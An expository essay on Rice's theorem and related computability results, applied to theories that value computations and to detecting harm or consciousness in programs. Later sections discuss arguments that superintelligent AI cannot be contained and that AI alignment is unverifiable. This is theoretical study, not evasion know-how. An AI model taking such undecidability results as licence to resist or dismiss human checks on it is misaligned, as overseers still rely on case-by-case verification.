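# Rice's theorem and the problem of valuing programs by the function they compute

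## Programs, functions and the value of computations

Rice's theorem is a result in computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems a mechanical procedure can solve. Henry Gordon Rice proved it in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. According to the theorem, no procedure can determine for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all such functions have the property or none do.

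Rice's theorem poses a problem for ethical views on which what matters is which computations take place. Such views have to say when two programs count as the same computation. A natural answer is that they do whenever they compute the same function, but Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can check this in general. A rule that counts only programs with identical text as the same is easy to apply, but it can be evaded by making a trivial change to the text.

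### Programs and what they compute

A program is a finite text that a fixed machine can execute on an input. Turing machines, the lambda calculus and the other standard models of computation encode programs differently but compute the same functions (Pavlovic, 2022, *Programs as Diagrams*). Inputs and outputs can be natural numbers. Every program text can have its own number, so a program can also take another program as its input, as a compiler does.

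Three small programs will serve as examples. The sign := stores the value on its right under the name on its left.

Program S:

```
input n
r := n × n
output r
```

Program S':

```
input k
q := k × k
output q
```

Program T:

```
input n
total := 0
odd := 1
repeat n times:
    total := total + odd
    odd := odd + 2
output total
```

S squares its input by multiplying. S' differs from S only in the names of its variables. T never multiplies anything: it adds up the first n odd numbers. A trace, the finite record of the states a program passes through in one run, makes the difference visible. On the input 4 the traces are these:

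| Program | States, in order | Output |
|---|---|---|
| S | n = 4; r = 16 | 16 |
| S' | k = 4; q = 16 | 16 |
| T | total and odd are 0 and 1; 1 and 3; 4 and 5; 9 and 7; 16 and 9 | 16 |

The agreement is true for every n, not only for 4. Neighbouring squares differ by an odd number, since (k + 1)² − k² = 2k + 1. After k rounds of the loop in T, total holds k² and odd holds 2k + 1, so the next round brings total to (k + 1)², and after n rounds total holds n².

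Not every program gets as far as an output. This one looks for a square root by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on:

```
input n
r := 0
while r × r is not equal to n:
    r := r + 1
output r
```

On the input 4, the root-finder stops at r = 2. On the input 5, it tries the squares 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on forever, because none of them equals 5 and the program has no instruction to stop once they exceed the input. A program therefore computes a partial function, which pairs each input on which the program halts with its output and is undefined on all other inputs. The root-finder's function is defined only on the perfect squares.

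Such programs are not mere blunders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* describes the cause of the failure, a search with no upper limit set in advance, and gives Stephen Kleene's theorem that a single search of this kind is enough to define any partial computable function. The failure is also not always as easy to spot as it is with the number 5. Take a program that halves its number when it is even, triples it and adds one when it is odd, and stops on reaching 1. The Collatz conjecture is that this program halts from every positive starting number.

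Each computable function has infinitely many programs. Adding a line to S that increases r by 1 and another that then decreases it by 1 gives a new program for the same function, and using 2, 3, and so on instead of 1 gives infinitely many more. Such padding is the easiest way to get new programs, but programs for the same function can also differ in more interesting ways. In Pavlovic's example, a program can double m by adding it to itself, multiplying it by 2, or searching for the smallest number whose half is m.

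### Three kinds of criterion

An agent that cares about some programs and not others needs a criterion, a rule that classifies each program, for example as "valued" or "not valued". Criteria differ in what they depend on.

A criterion is extensional if any two programs that compute the same function either both meet it or both fail it. "Computes squaring" and "halts on every input" are both extensional. S, S' and T compute the same function, so they either all meet or all fail any given extensional criterion, however different their internal workings.

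A syntactic criterion depends only on the program's text. The strictest kind accepts exactly one text. If it accepts S, it rejects S', even though the two differ only in their choice of letters.

An intensional criterion depends on how a program computes, so it can distinguish programs that compute the same function. It need not depend on every detail of the program's text. For example, T meets the criterion "goes through more rounds of a loop on larger inputs", while S and S' both fail it because neither has a loop.

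| Criterion | Verdicts on S and S' | Verdicts on S and T |
|---|---|---|
| Extensional: computes squaring | same | same |
| Syntactic: has exactly the text of S | different | different |
| Intensional: needs more rounds on larger inputs | same | different |

Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, places programs at the top, functions at the bottom and algorithms in between. A professor who assigns mergesort, a method for sorting lists, as homework will get back many different programs for one algorithm. Quicksort is a different algorithm for the same function. Yanofsky observes that any rule about when two programs are "essentially" the same has to fall between counting no two programs as the same and counting all programs for one function as the same. Where it should fall is disputed. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue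 that no equivalence relation on programs captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". Intensional criteria are therefore easy to illustrate, but there may be no right one.

### Decidable questions and the halting problem

A question about programs is decidable if one procedure answers it correctly in finite time for every case. For example, whether a program contains a multiplication sign is decidable, because a procedure can check the whole text. A question is semi-decidable if one procedure confirms every "yes" in finite time but may give no answer otherwise.

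The halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program halts on a given input, is the standard example of a problem that is semi-decidable but not decidable. It is semi-decidable because one can run the program and answer "yes" if it halts. If the program has not halted after a million steps, that alone is no evidence about whether it will halt in the next million. Lecture notes from York University (2019) describe halting as having a verifier but no decider.

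In 1937, Alan Turing published the proof that no decider exists. He once explained it to Christopher Strachey in a railway carriage, but Strachey forgot the details and was uneasy that the proof might be long. Strachey (1965) worked out a version that takes up a few lines of a letter to *The Computer Journal*. The argument below is closely related and gives a program its own text as input.

Suppose somebody has written a program H that takes a text p and an input x, always halts, and correctly answers "halts" or "never halts" according to what p does on x. Then anyone can write the following program, D, with H as a part of it:

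```
input p
if H(p, p) answers "halts": loop forever
otherwise: stop
```

When D runs on its own text, H must output either that D halts or that it never halts. If H outputs that D halts, D enters its loop and never halts. If H outputs that D never halts, D stops at once. H is wrong in both cases, so no such H exists. The proof assumes nothing about how H works, so a more sophisticated H would fail in the same way.

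Another consequence will matter for agents that want something *not* to happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Emil Post with observing that a question is decidable exactly when both its "yes" cases and its "no" cases are semi-decidable, because if the two confirming procedures are run in alternation, one of them must eventually finish. Halting is semi-decidable but not decidable, so "never halts" is not even semi-decidable. Any correct general method for confirming that programs run forever will therefore miss some that do.

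Undecidability means only that no single procedure is right about every program. People can still settle the question for particular programs, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out about Rice's theorem. The same is true of halting. For example, anyone can see that S halts on every input.

### Value that attaches to computations

A computationalist theory of value holds that value belongs to the computations that physical processes realize, not to physical states. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) gives one formal version, as part of a theory of how an agent that is part of the physical world should reason and decide. The agent's loss depends on which computations the universe runs and on what they output.

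In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a podcast interview, Filan asked how an agent that values computations could want something as ordinary as paperclips. Kosoy answered that fundamental physics describes things like quarks, so an agent that cared about paperclips directly would need an elaborate set of rules for translating between the two. The agent can instead care about the computations that make up a model of physics with paperclips in it. The theory also makes it easy to care about things one never observes, such as a stranger's suffering, because the relevant computation runs whether or not anybody is watching.

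The drawback is that a thing and a simulation of it have the same value. Filan challenged Kosoy on this with an example of two worlds, one that runs on quantum mechanics and contains a simulation of a classical world, and one that runs on classical mechanics and contains a simulation of a quantum world. Kosoy agreed that the agent cannot really prefer one to the other. Some readers will take that as a refutation. Kosoy grants that one may find it objectionable, but adds that one may also find it liberating, because puzzles about whether we live in a simulation become less troubling.

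Two simple cases show what a preference about computations looks like. In one, an agent wants a certain experience. Kosoy's example is a nice bath with some tasty food: the agent wants the universe to run the agent's own program on the input that corresponds to lying in the bath. In the other, an agent wants a certain simulation never to run, say a detailed simulation of a person in agony. Yudkowsky, in *Nonperson Predicates*, explains how such a thing might come about with no malice at all. A machine that tries to predict people as accurately as possible may build models of them so detailed that the models are themselves people, and it may build and discard a great many. (Kosoy and Appel's original theory has no room for a preference against a program's running; *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) revises the mathematics to allow one.)

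Neither agent can act on its preference without a rule for when two programs are the same computation. Let squaring stand in for whatever the agent cares about, and call it the valued function, meaning a function whose computation the agent counts as good or bad in itself. Suppose the agent wants squaring to take place, had S in mind, and learns that a machine is running S' instead. Most people would say that the agent has what it wanted. If the machine is running T, people may disagree. One person will say that the machine is squaring numbers and that this is all the agent wanted, and another that adding up odd numbers is a different activity with the same result. In the case of the bath, T corresponds to a program that responds to every input exactly as the bather would but through different internal steps, and the agent has to know whether to be pleased that it is running.

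An agent that wants to prevent a simulation of a person in agony needs a rule for which programs to forbid. If the rule is too narrow, it allows the same program with renamed variables, and the person in agony exists. If the rule is too wide, it forbids harmless programs.

Two programs can give the same result on one input and still compute different functions. Given the input 2, a squaring program and a doubling program both output 4. They are distinguished by their behaviour on all inputs, which is the function each computes. The extensional criterion also appeals to computationalists. Someone who does not mind whether silicon or nerve cells carry out a computation has already set aside much physical detail as irrelevant, and it seems a short step to set aside the wording of the program as well.

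### The dilemma

The difficulty can now take the form of numbered statements. The first five are premises, and the sixth follows from them.

1. What an agent counts as good or bad in itself is that certain computations take place.
2. To act on this, the agent needs a criterion that separates the programs whose running counts as a valued computation from those whose running does not.
3. The criterion must be decidable: the agent must have one procedure that gives the right verdict, in finite time, on any program it may meet.
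4. If the criterion is extensional, it is not decidable, unless it gives the same verdict on every program.
5. If the criterion accepts only identical text, then a trivial rewriting, such as S' for S, reverses the verdict, although hardly anyone would say that the computation had changed.
6. So an agent that accepts premises 1 to 3 and is not content with a criterion that renaming can defeat must find one that lies between the function and the text.

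Premise 1 is the computationalist theory of value, premise 4 is Rice's theorem, and premise 5 rests on the fact that a function has many programs. A critic might well attack premise 3 first, since people use many standards that they cannot apply in every case. Premise 3 is also too lenient in one respect, because a "finite time" could be longer than the age of the universe. A bounded agent, which has limited time and memory for evaluating programs, needs its verdicts sooner.

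Pavlovic, writing about computer science and not about value, describes two responses to Rice's theorem. The first is to drop extensionality and study how programs work, which leads to the theory of algorithms and the resources they use. The second is to keep extensionality and drop decidability, which leads to the mathematical study of what programs mean. An agent with a valued function could take the first by looking for an intensional criterion, or the second by giving up premise 3 and accepting a criterion that will sometimes return no verdict.

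## Rice's theorem, proved for a valued function

Premise 4 of the dilemma is a theorem, so an agent cannot get around it, however clever it is. If the agent values squaring and does not care how a machine computes the squares, it needs a way to decide whether a program computes squaring. Two quite different short proofs show that it cannot have one.

### The exact statement

Logicians call the number of a program text its index, so a criterion for programs picks out a set of indices. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) calls such a set an "index set" if, whenever programs i and j compute the same function and i is in the set, j is in it too. A criterion is extensional exactly when it picks out an index set. For example, the indices of all programs that compute squaring form an index set, which contains the indices of S, S' and T and infinitely many others. The set that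 contains only the index of S is not an index set, because it leaves out the index of S'.

An index set is trivial if it is empty or contains every number. Rice's theorem is then one line long:

> Every non-trivial index set is undecidable.

"Non-trivial" is a weak condition that requires only that at least one program meets the criterion and at least one fails it. "Computes squaring" is non-trivial because S meets it and a doubling program does not. "Solves the halting problem" is trivial in this sense because no program meets it, so a procedure that always answers "no" is always right.

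Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, stated the theorem for sets of numbers instead of functions. In that version, a program describes the set of all the values it outputs, and the theorem is about properties of such sets. Rice concluded that no general method can extract from a program "any information about the set of which the function is a characterization". This is slightly too strong, since running a program can reveal some of its outputs. The theorem shows that no method can correctly answer a non-trivial yes-or-no question about the set for every program.

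### A test for squaring would solve the halting problem

Let M be any program together with an input for it, so that M either halts or runs forever. Build the following program, X_M, around it:

```
input n
run M until it halts, and ignore its output
r := n × n
output r
```

The run of M does not depend on n. If M halts, X_M reaches its third line on every input n and outputs n². If M runs forever, X_M never outputs anything. So X_M computes squaring exactly when M halts.

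Suppose a program Q decides whether any given program computes squaring. To find out whether M halts, we could write out the text of X_M and give it to Q. If Q outputs "yes", M halts, and if Q outputs "no", M runs forever. Both steps finish, because writing out X_M only means pasting the text of M into a template, and Q always halts by assumption. We never have to run M or X_M. Q and the template together would therefore decide the halting problem, which no program can do, so Q does not exist.

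The root-finder is a good example of M. It stops on the input 4, so X_M computes squaring after a short delay. Changing the 4 to a 5, a single character in X_M, makes the root-finder run forever, so X_M computes the function that is undefined everywhere.

M can also be a search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem: positive whole numbers a, b, c and k, with k greater than 2, such that aᵏ + bᵏ = cᵏ. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, implies that this search never ends, so this X_M does not compute squaring. Q would have to determine this from a dozen lines of code. It would also have to settle every other conjecture that a single counterexample could refute.

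The argument doesn't depend on squaring, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the proof for any non-trivial index set. Suppose the function that is undefined everywhere fails the criterion. Some program A meets it, because the criterion is non-trivial. Change the end of X_M so that, after M halts, it runs A on n and outputs the result. The new program computes the same function as A if M halts, and is undefined everywhere if M does not, so it meets the criterion exactly when M halts. If the function that is undefined everywhere does meet the criterion, the same argument works for the opposite criterion. Anyone who could decide one could decide the other by swapping "yes" and "no".

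The proof uses the assumption that the criterion is extensional only once. When M halts, X_M computes the same function as S, so Q must give the same result for both programs, even if M takes a trillion years to halt. An agent might object that when it decided to value squaring, it didn't have in mind a program that starts with a trillion years of useless work. This may be reasonable, but it is an objection to using an extensional criterion, and whether the things people value are extensional is a separate question.

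### A program that does the opposite of its verdict

The other proof relies on Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 and does not involve halting. The recursion theorem lets a program use its own text as data. Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, reports that Kleene's proof of it took up the last two lines of a section in a short note. When students asked Kleene how he had found it, he replied, perhaps not seriously, that he had "fiddled around".

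The theorem is that for every program F with two inputs, there is a program Z with one input such that running Z on n has the same result as running F on the text of Z and n.

To prove it, write P[t] for the one-input program made by fixing the first input of a two-input program P at the text t. The text of P[t] can be produced from P and t by pasting, as with X_M. Let W be the program that takes a text t and a number n, produces the text of t[t], and runs F on that text and n. Let Z be W[W]. Running Z on n then means running W on the text of W and n. W produces the text of W[W], which is the text of Z, and runs F on that text and n, as the theorem requires. For instance, if F only outputs its first input, Z prints its own text.

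Suppose again that Q decides "computes squaring", and let F be this program:

```
input t, n
if Q(t) answers "yes": output n + n
otherwise: output n × n
```

By the recursion theorem, some program Z does the same with its own text in place of t. Z doubles every input if Q classifies it as computing squaring and squares every input otherwise, so Q is wrong in both cases. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) generalizes the argument, replacing squaring with any function that has the property and doubling with any function that lacks it.

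Unlike the argument from halting, this proof directly gives a particular program on which a particular test fails. The construction turns the text of any proposed test for squaring into a program Z that the test either answers incorrectly or never answers. If the test never answers, Z runs forever and computes nothing, so the correct answer is "no". Adding Z to the test as a special case does not help, because the amended test is a new program with a new Z.

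If an agent publishes its criterion, anyone can therefore write a program that the criterion misclassifies. Once Q's output on Z is known, it is easy to tell what Z computes. Q must misclassify Z, but another test could classify this Z correctly without difficulty.

### How hard the question is

Some undecidable questions are harder than others. "Outputs 49 on input 7" is a non-trivial extensional criterion and therefore undecidable, but it is semi-decidable, because if a program meets it, running the program on 7 will eventually show this. "Computes squaring" is not even semi-decidable. Writing out the two criteria in terms of traces makes the reason clearer.

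- A program p outputs 49 on input 7 if *there is* a trace s such that s is the complete trace of p on 7 and ends with the output 49.
- A program p computes squaring if *for every* n *there is* a trace s such that s is the complete trace of p on n and ends with the output n².

Once n and s are fixed, the rest is decidable, because a procedure can check a finite trace against the program line by line. The questions are hard because the quantifiers in front, "there is" and "for every", range over infinitely many cases.

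The arithmetical hierarchy, which Kleene and Andrzej Mostowski developed in the 1940s, sorts questions by the quantifiers they need in front of a decidable core. Σ (sigma) stands for a question that starts with "there is", and Π (pi) for one that starts with "for every". The subscript counts the alternating blocks of quantifiers. The superscript 0 means the quantifiers range over single numbers, which can encode texts and traces, and not over infinite sets of numbers.

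| Criterion for a program | Quantifiers | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a multiplication sign | none needed | decidable |
| Outputs 49 on input 7 | there is | Σ⁰₁ |
| Never outputs 49 on input 7 | for every | Π⁰₁ |
| Halts on only finitely many inputs | there is, for every | Σ⁰₂ |
| Computes squaring | for every, there is | Π⁰₂ |

The Σ⁰₁ questions are exactly the semi-decidable ones. A procedure can test 0, 1, 2 and so on, and it will find a number with the required property if one exists.

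So far this shows only that "computes squaring" is no higher than Π⁰₂. Perhaps a cleverer wording would need fewer quantifiers. In fact none does, because the criterion is Π⁰₂-complete, which means that it is itself a Π⁰₂ question and that a mechanical translation turns every other Π⁰₂ question into a case of it. Take any question of the form "for every n, is there an s such that R(n, s)?", where R is decidable, and write this program:

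```
input n
s := 0
while R(n, s) is false:
    s := s + 1
output n × n
```

The program gets past its loop on every input, and so computes squaring, exactly when the answer to the question is "yes". For example, let R(n, s) mean that s is greater than n and that s and s + 2 are both prime. The program then computes squaring if and only if there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. A test for squaring would therefore settle whether there are infinitely many such pairs, as well as every other question of the same form.

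We can measure the difficulty by asking what extra help would be enough. In 1939, Turing introduced the oracle, an imaginary device that answers every question of a certain kind in a single step. An agent with an oracle for the halting problem can decide whether p outputs 49 on input 7, by asking whether p halts on 7 and running p if it does. By checking 0, 1, 2 and so on in the same way, it will eventually find an input where p outputs a wrong number or fails to halt, if there is one. But if p computes squaring, the checks go on forever and the agent never gets a "yes".

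Even with the halting oracle, no program can decide whether an arbitrary ordinary program computes squaring. The proof that no ordinary program decides halting for all ordinary programs also works unchanged for programs that can query the halting oracle, so none of them decides halting for all programs of their own kind. Whether such a program halts is a Σ⁰₂ question, so whether it runs forever is a Π⁰₂ question, which the translation above turns into a question about squaring. If the halting oracle were enough to decide "computes squaring", it would also be enough to decide halting for programs that use the oracle, which the proof rules out.

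An agent can settle more questions if it gives provisional verdicts and revises them. For halting, it can answer "runs forever" at the start and switch to "halts" if the program halts. It switches at most once and its last answer is right, although nobody watching can be sure that a given "runs forever" is the last answer. Joseph Shoenfield proved in 1959 that the questions one can settle this way, with any finite number of switches in each case, are exactly those that a halting oracle decides. Whether a program computes squaring is not one of them, so whatever rule the agent uses to revise its verdicts, on some program it will either settle on the wrong answer or keep switching forever.

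### What an agent can confirm

If the agent settles for a procedure that only confirms valued programs, it needs to know which extensional criteria are semi-decidable.

Rice described one way to construct semi-decidable criteria for sets, which translates to functions as follows. One program generates a list, possibly infinite, of finite sets of input-output pairs. One entry might be the single pair (7, 49), and another the pairs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4). A second program runs the program under examination on more and more inputs for more and more steps, and answers "yes" as soon as the input-output pairs found so far include every pair in some entry. Rice conjectured that, in his setting, every semi-decidable criterion arises this way.

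The conjecture was right, and it is now called the Rice–Shapiro theorem, after Rice and Norman Shapiro. A finite part of a function f is a function that consists of finitely many of f's input-output pairs and is undefined elsewhere. According to the theorem, if an extensional criterion is semi-decidable, then a computable function f meets it exactly when some finite part of f meets it.

The proof has two halves, and squaring can again stand in for f. Let C be a semi-decidable extensional criterion. Suppose that squaring meets C but no finite part of squaring does. For any M, consider this program:

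```
input n
run M for n steps
if M has halted: loop forever
otherwise: output n × n
```

If M never halts, the program computes squaring and meets C. If M halts after k steps, the program outputs squares only for inputs below k, so it computes a finite part of squaring and fails C. The procedure that confirms C would thus confirm exactly those M that never halt. But non-halting is not semi-decidable, so some finite part of squaring must meet C.

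For the other half, suppose that a finite part of squaring, call it d, meets C but that squaring does not. Use this program instead:

```
input n
if n is not among the inputs of d: run M until it halts
output n × n
```

The program computes d and meets C if M never halts, but computes squaring and fails C if M halts. The procedure for C could therefore again be used to confirm, for any program that never halts, that it never halts, which is impossible.

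It follows that "computes squaring" is not semi-decidable, since no finite part of the squaring function is itself the squaring function. The agent can choose a weaker criterion that it can confirm, such as "outputs the right square on every input up to 1,000", but any such criterion also accepts programs that don't compute squaring. If the agent can confirm a criterion C, and squaring meets C, then there is a number N such that any program that correctly squares the numbers up to N meets C. This includes a program that squares its input up to N and outputs 0 from then on. The agent can make N larger by choosing a stricter criterion, but there will always be some such N.

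It is even harder to confirm that a program is *harmless*. Suppose that harmlessness is extensional, that at least one program is not harmless, and that the function that is undefined everywhere is harmless, since a program for it never outputs anything. (A program could simulate a person in agony forever without outputting anything, but an extensional criterion cannot distinguish it from an empty loop.) The function that is undefined everywhere has no input-output pairs, so it is a finite part of every function. If harmlessness were semi-decidable, every function would therefore be harmless, contrary to the assumption. So no procedure confirms all harmless programs and no others. A cautious procedure can still confirm some harmless programs, but it will miss others.

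Rice's theorem follows, because if a criterion is decidable, then both it and its opposite are semi-decidable. The function that is undefined everywhere meets one of the two, and by the argument just given every function then meets that one, so the criterion is trivial. Rice's own proof in 1953 used the set of all numbers in place of the undefined function. That set includes every other set of numbers, so it has every semi-decidable property that any of them has. Since it cannot have both a decidable property and its opposite, one of the two must hold for no set, and the property is trivial.

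The Rice–Shapiro theorem also limits what an agent gains by reading code. Kavvos (2016), in *On the Semantics of Intensionality*, contrasts two views of a program: as a black box, where only its behaviour counts, and as a white box, which one can open to look at the inner workings. An agent with a white box can confirm no more extensional criteria than an agent with a black box. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) states that the properties that are semi-decidable from a program are exactly those that are semi-decidable from an oracle for the function, which supplies only outputs. Reading the code may still save a great deal of time, since a program can take years to output 49 even when a glance at its text would show that it will.

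### If every program is sure to halt

Much of the difficulty so far has come from programs that never halt. Suppose the agent is guaranteed to meet only programs that halt on every input, which means they compute total functions. "Outputs 49 on input 7" is then decidable, because the agent can run the program on 7 and check the output. Some non-trivial extensional criteria are therefore decidable under this guarantee, and Rice's theorem no longer holds as stated.

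The guarantee does not rescue squaring. Let Q' be a test that is supposed to give the right answer for every program that halts on every input. It may do anything at all on other programs. By the recursion theorem, someone can write this program:

```
input n
run Q' on this program's own text for n steps
if Q' has answered "yes": output n × n + 1
otherwise: output n × n
```

The program halts on every input n, because it runs Q' for only n steps. Q' must therefore return an answer about the program after some number of steps k. If the answer is "yes", the program outputs wrong squares from k onwards. If the answer is "no", the program outputs the right square on every input. Q' is wrong in both cases.

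The general result is the Kreisel–Lacombe–Shoenfield–Tseitin theorem. Georg Kreisel, Daniel Lacombe and Shoenfield published it in the 1950s, and Grigori Tseitin found it independently. Suppose a procedure decides an extensional criterion for all programs that halt on every input. Then for each total computable function f there is a number N such that every total computable function that agrees with f on the inputs below N gets the same verdict as f. Moschovakis gives a proof that also shows how to compute a suitable N from a program for f.

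With the guarantee, the agent gets a reliable "no" as well as a reliable "yes", but only for criteria where finitely many outputs settle the verdict on each function. "Computes squaring" is not such a criterion, because for any N, a program can output the correct squares for inputs below N and 0 for the rest.

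## What the theorem assumes about value

Rice's theorem is about programs and the functions they compute, and values do not come into it. Anyone who wants to draw a conclusion from it about an agent's values has to assume four things:

- Whether a program has the valued property depends only on the function it computes.
- Some computable functions have the property and others lack it.
- The agent needs a verdict on every program.
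- The agent needs a procedure that always answers and never errs.

Together, these imply that the agent cannot have what it needs. But each of them has opponents.

Yudkowsky describes a machine that models people in such detail that the models are themselves people. A test for which programs are people when they run would be useful. But if being a person is a property of the partial function that a program computes, and some programs are people while S is not, then by Rice's theorem no procedure can decide which programs are people. The inference is valid, so the dispute is about whether those conditions hold.

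### The case for looking only at the function

The case is simple when only a machine's effects matter. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem to AI systems on the grounds that "safety is about what the system does, not about its source code". If two programs send the same signals to a power station in every situation, people living nearby have little reason to care which one is running.

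An agent that values computations in themselves needs a different argument, usually one from the philosophy of mind. According to the computational theory of mind, which Hilary Putnam proposed in 1960, a brain's computations give rise to the mind. *On The Computability of Detecting Machine Consciousness* (Hertel, 2025) connects this theory with Michael Arbib's 1961 result that for every neural network there is a finite-state machine that computes the same function. If consciousness is a by-product of the function a brain computes, the equivalent machine should be conscious too.

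A thought experiment that David Chalmers popularized in the 1990s also supports this. A chip replaces one nerve cell in a brain and responds to every signal exactly as the cell did. The rest of the brain works as before, and the person keeps saying the same things. Chips then replace the other cells one by one. It would be strange if the person's experience faded out along the way while the person went on describing it. A defender of the extensional criterion can add that nothing limits the size of the parts. Anything with the same inputs and outputs could replace whole regions at a time, and finally the whole brain, so that only the function remains. This last step is the weakest. Replacing a part seems harmless because the rest of the brain goes on working as before, but replacing the whole brain at once leaves no other part to do so.

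Another argument starts from the evidence we use to judge that other people are conscious, which is what they do and say. Two programs that compute the same function give the same answer to every question, including "Are you in pain?". If only one of them suffers, no conversation could reveal it. Reading the code could reveal a difference between the programs, but not whether that difference matters.

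Finally, the function computed gives a clear criterion for treating two programs as equivalent. If Blass and colleagues are right that no equivalence relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm", anyone who rejects this extensional criterion has to choose another that others will dispute.

### The case that the process matters

Consider this program:

```
input n
simulate a person in agony for an hour, and ignore the result
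r := n × n
output r
```

Suppose a program simulates an hour of agony and then squares its input. It computes the same function as S, a program that only squares its input. If value depends only on the function computed, running the first program is exactly as harmless as running S, which few people will accept. The first program is X_M from the proof of Rice's theorem, with the simulation as M. The proof assumes that X_M and S get the same verdict whenever M halts, so anyone who objects to the hour of agony also rejects that assumption.

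Hertel uses the same idea to argue that Rice's theorem does not settle whether a procedure could detect machine consciousness. Let K be a program that ignores its input, becomes conscious in as few steps as any program can, and then accepts. A program that accepts at once also accepts every input, but it is never conscious, so consciousness is not an extensional property. Adding K at the start of any unconscious program makes that program conscious on every input, and adding K just before it accepts makes it conscious only on the inputs it accepts. Neither change affects which inputs the program accepts.

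It is an open problem whether one can also go the other way and turn any conscious program into an unconscious one with the same behaviour. A giant table of a person's replies to every conversation up to some length would be one such unconscious program if looking up a reply is not thinking, but philosophers disagree about whether it is.

A defender of the extensional criterion can deny that K exists by holding that no program that ignores its input and always gives the same output is conscious. This position is consistent, but it implies that a simulation of an entire human life contains no experience if the program discards the results.

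Value may well depend instead on the functions that a program's *parts* compute. The program above would then be bad because one of its parts computes what a person in agony computes. But accepting this means giving up the extensional criterion, because two programs for squaring can have different parts and so could differ in value.

Substrate independence ("silicon or nerve cells, it makes no difference") therefore does not imply that "only the function matters". It allows a different material to carry out the same steps, but this does not mean that different steps would be enough. Hertel blurs this distinction by arguing that a simulation of a conscious program is conscious because it "is computing the same function". But the program that accepts at once also computes the same function as K. The argument works only if a simulation goes through corresponding steps.

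Functionalism, the best-known philosophical relative of the computational theory, does not require the extensional criterion either, despite its name. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes, its effects and its relations to other mental states, whereas behaviourists look only at stimulus and response. The relations between mental states are internal to the mind, so a functionalist can treat S and T as different.

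Matthew Fox, in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, gives examples that do not depend on consciousness. In one, a program writes a secret into its memory, erases it, and then runs exactly as a harmless program does. The two programs have the same outputs, but anyone watching the first one's memory learns the secret. Speed can matter too. Fox imagines a ChatGPT that takes a year to answer each question, and a self-driving bus carrying twenty schoolchildren that has less than a second to choose a course. He conjectures that a program must answer within some time limit to count as intelligent or moral. If so, neither intelligence nor morality is extensional, because adding useless steps can push any program past the limit without changing the function it computes.

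These examples matter less to an agent that values computations for their own sake. A slow bus controller is bad because it leads to a crash, but a simulation of a happy life may be no worse for running slowly. The hour of agony is a better objection because the harm is in the computation itself.

### If the process matters, is the question decidable?

Some properties of the process are easy to decide. Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, give the example "runs for at least seven steps on input 1776". We can decide it by running the program on 1776 and checking whether it stops before the seventh step. T has the property because it goes through its loop 1,776 times, and S lacks it because it finishes in three lines. The property is non-trivial and decidable. This does not contradict Rice's theorem, because S and T compute the same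 function, and the theorem covers only properties that depend on the function alone.

Their other example, "fails to halt on some input", is undecidable, but they point out that Rice's theorem for accepted sets does not directly apply to it. A program can fail to accept an input either by halting and rejecting it or by running forever, and the set of accepted inputs is the same in both cases. In the version for partial functions, the property is extensional, so the theorem applies. Whether the theorem covers a property therefore depends on what counts as a program's behaviour.

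Rejecting the extensional criterion does not guarantee a decidable one. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* notes that some properties outside the theorem's reach are also undecidable. One example is "computes squaring and has an even number of characters". This property is not extensional, because adding a space to a program that has it removes the property without changing the function computed. But if a test for it existed, one could decide whether any program computes squaring by adding a space to programs of odd length before testing them, and Rice's theorem rules that out.

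The same goes for time limits. Take the property "outputs the right square on every input within the time limit", where the limit grows generously with the input, and consider this program:

```
input n
run M for n steps
if M has halted: output n × n + 1
otherwise: output n × n
```

The program in this example has the property exactly when M never halts, so the property is undecidable. Fox writes that superintelligence "may well be decidable" if it involves a time limit. Rice's theorem does not rule that out, but this example gives little reason to expect it.

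Fox mainly criticizes *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), which attracted wide press attention when a journal published it in 2021. The paper states Rice's theorem as if it covered every property that some programs have and others lack, and applies it to "display superintelligence". Fox is right to object, because the seven-step property is a counterexample to the theorem in that form.

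Their argument about harm is stronger because it does not use Rice's theorem. Their program works like X_M, except that its last step is to run a routine that harms people rather than to square its input, so a test for harm would solve the halting problem. They need to assume only that running M harms nobody, which they justify by saying that a Turing machine is isolated from the outside world. Fox accepts that containment is undecidable if it concerns outputs alone, but thinks that a good definition would also cover leaks that happen while the program runs.

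### What Hertel proves about consciousness

The argument about harm does not carry over to consciousness, because isolating M prevents it from affecting anyone outside but not from having experiences. If a detector reports that a program that runs M and then K is conscious, it does not follow that M halted, since M itself may have been conscious while it ran.

Hertel gets around this with a different construction. The main assumption is that some computations are conscious and others are not, that ordinary software is not, and that any simulation of a conscious computation is conscious. Suppose that C is a detector that correctly answers, for every program and input, whether the program is ever conscious when it runs on that input. Suppose also that C itself is never conscious. Then someone can write the following program, E:

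```
input p
if C(p, p) answers "conscious": stop
otherwise: run K
```

When E runs on its own text, it stops without having been conscious if C outputs "conscious". If C outputs "not conscious", E runs K and becomes conscious. C is wrong either way, so no unconscious program can be a perfect detector. The proof does not cover conscious detectors. If C is conscious while it examines E, E is also conscious because it runs C, so the output "conscious" is correct.

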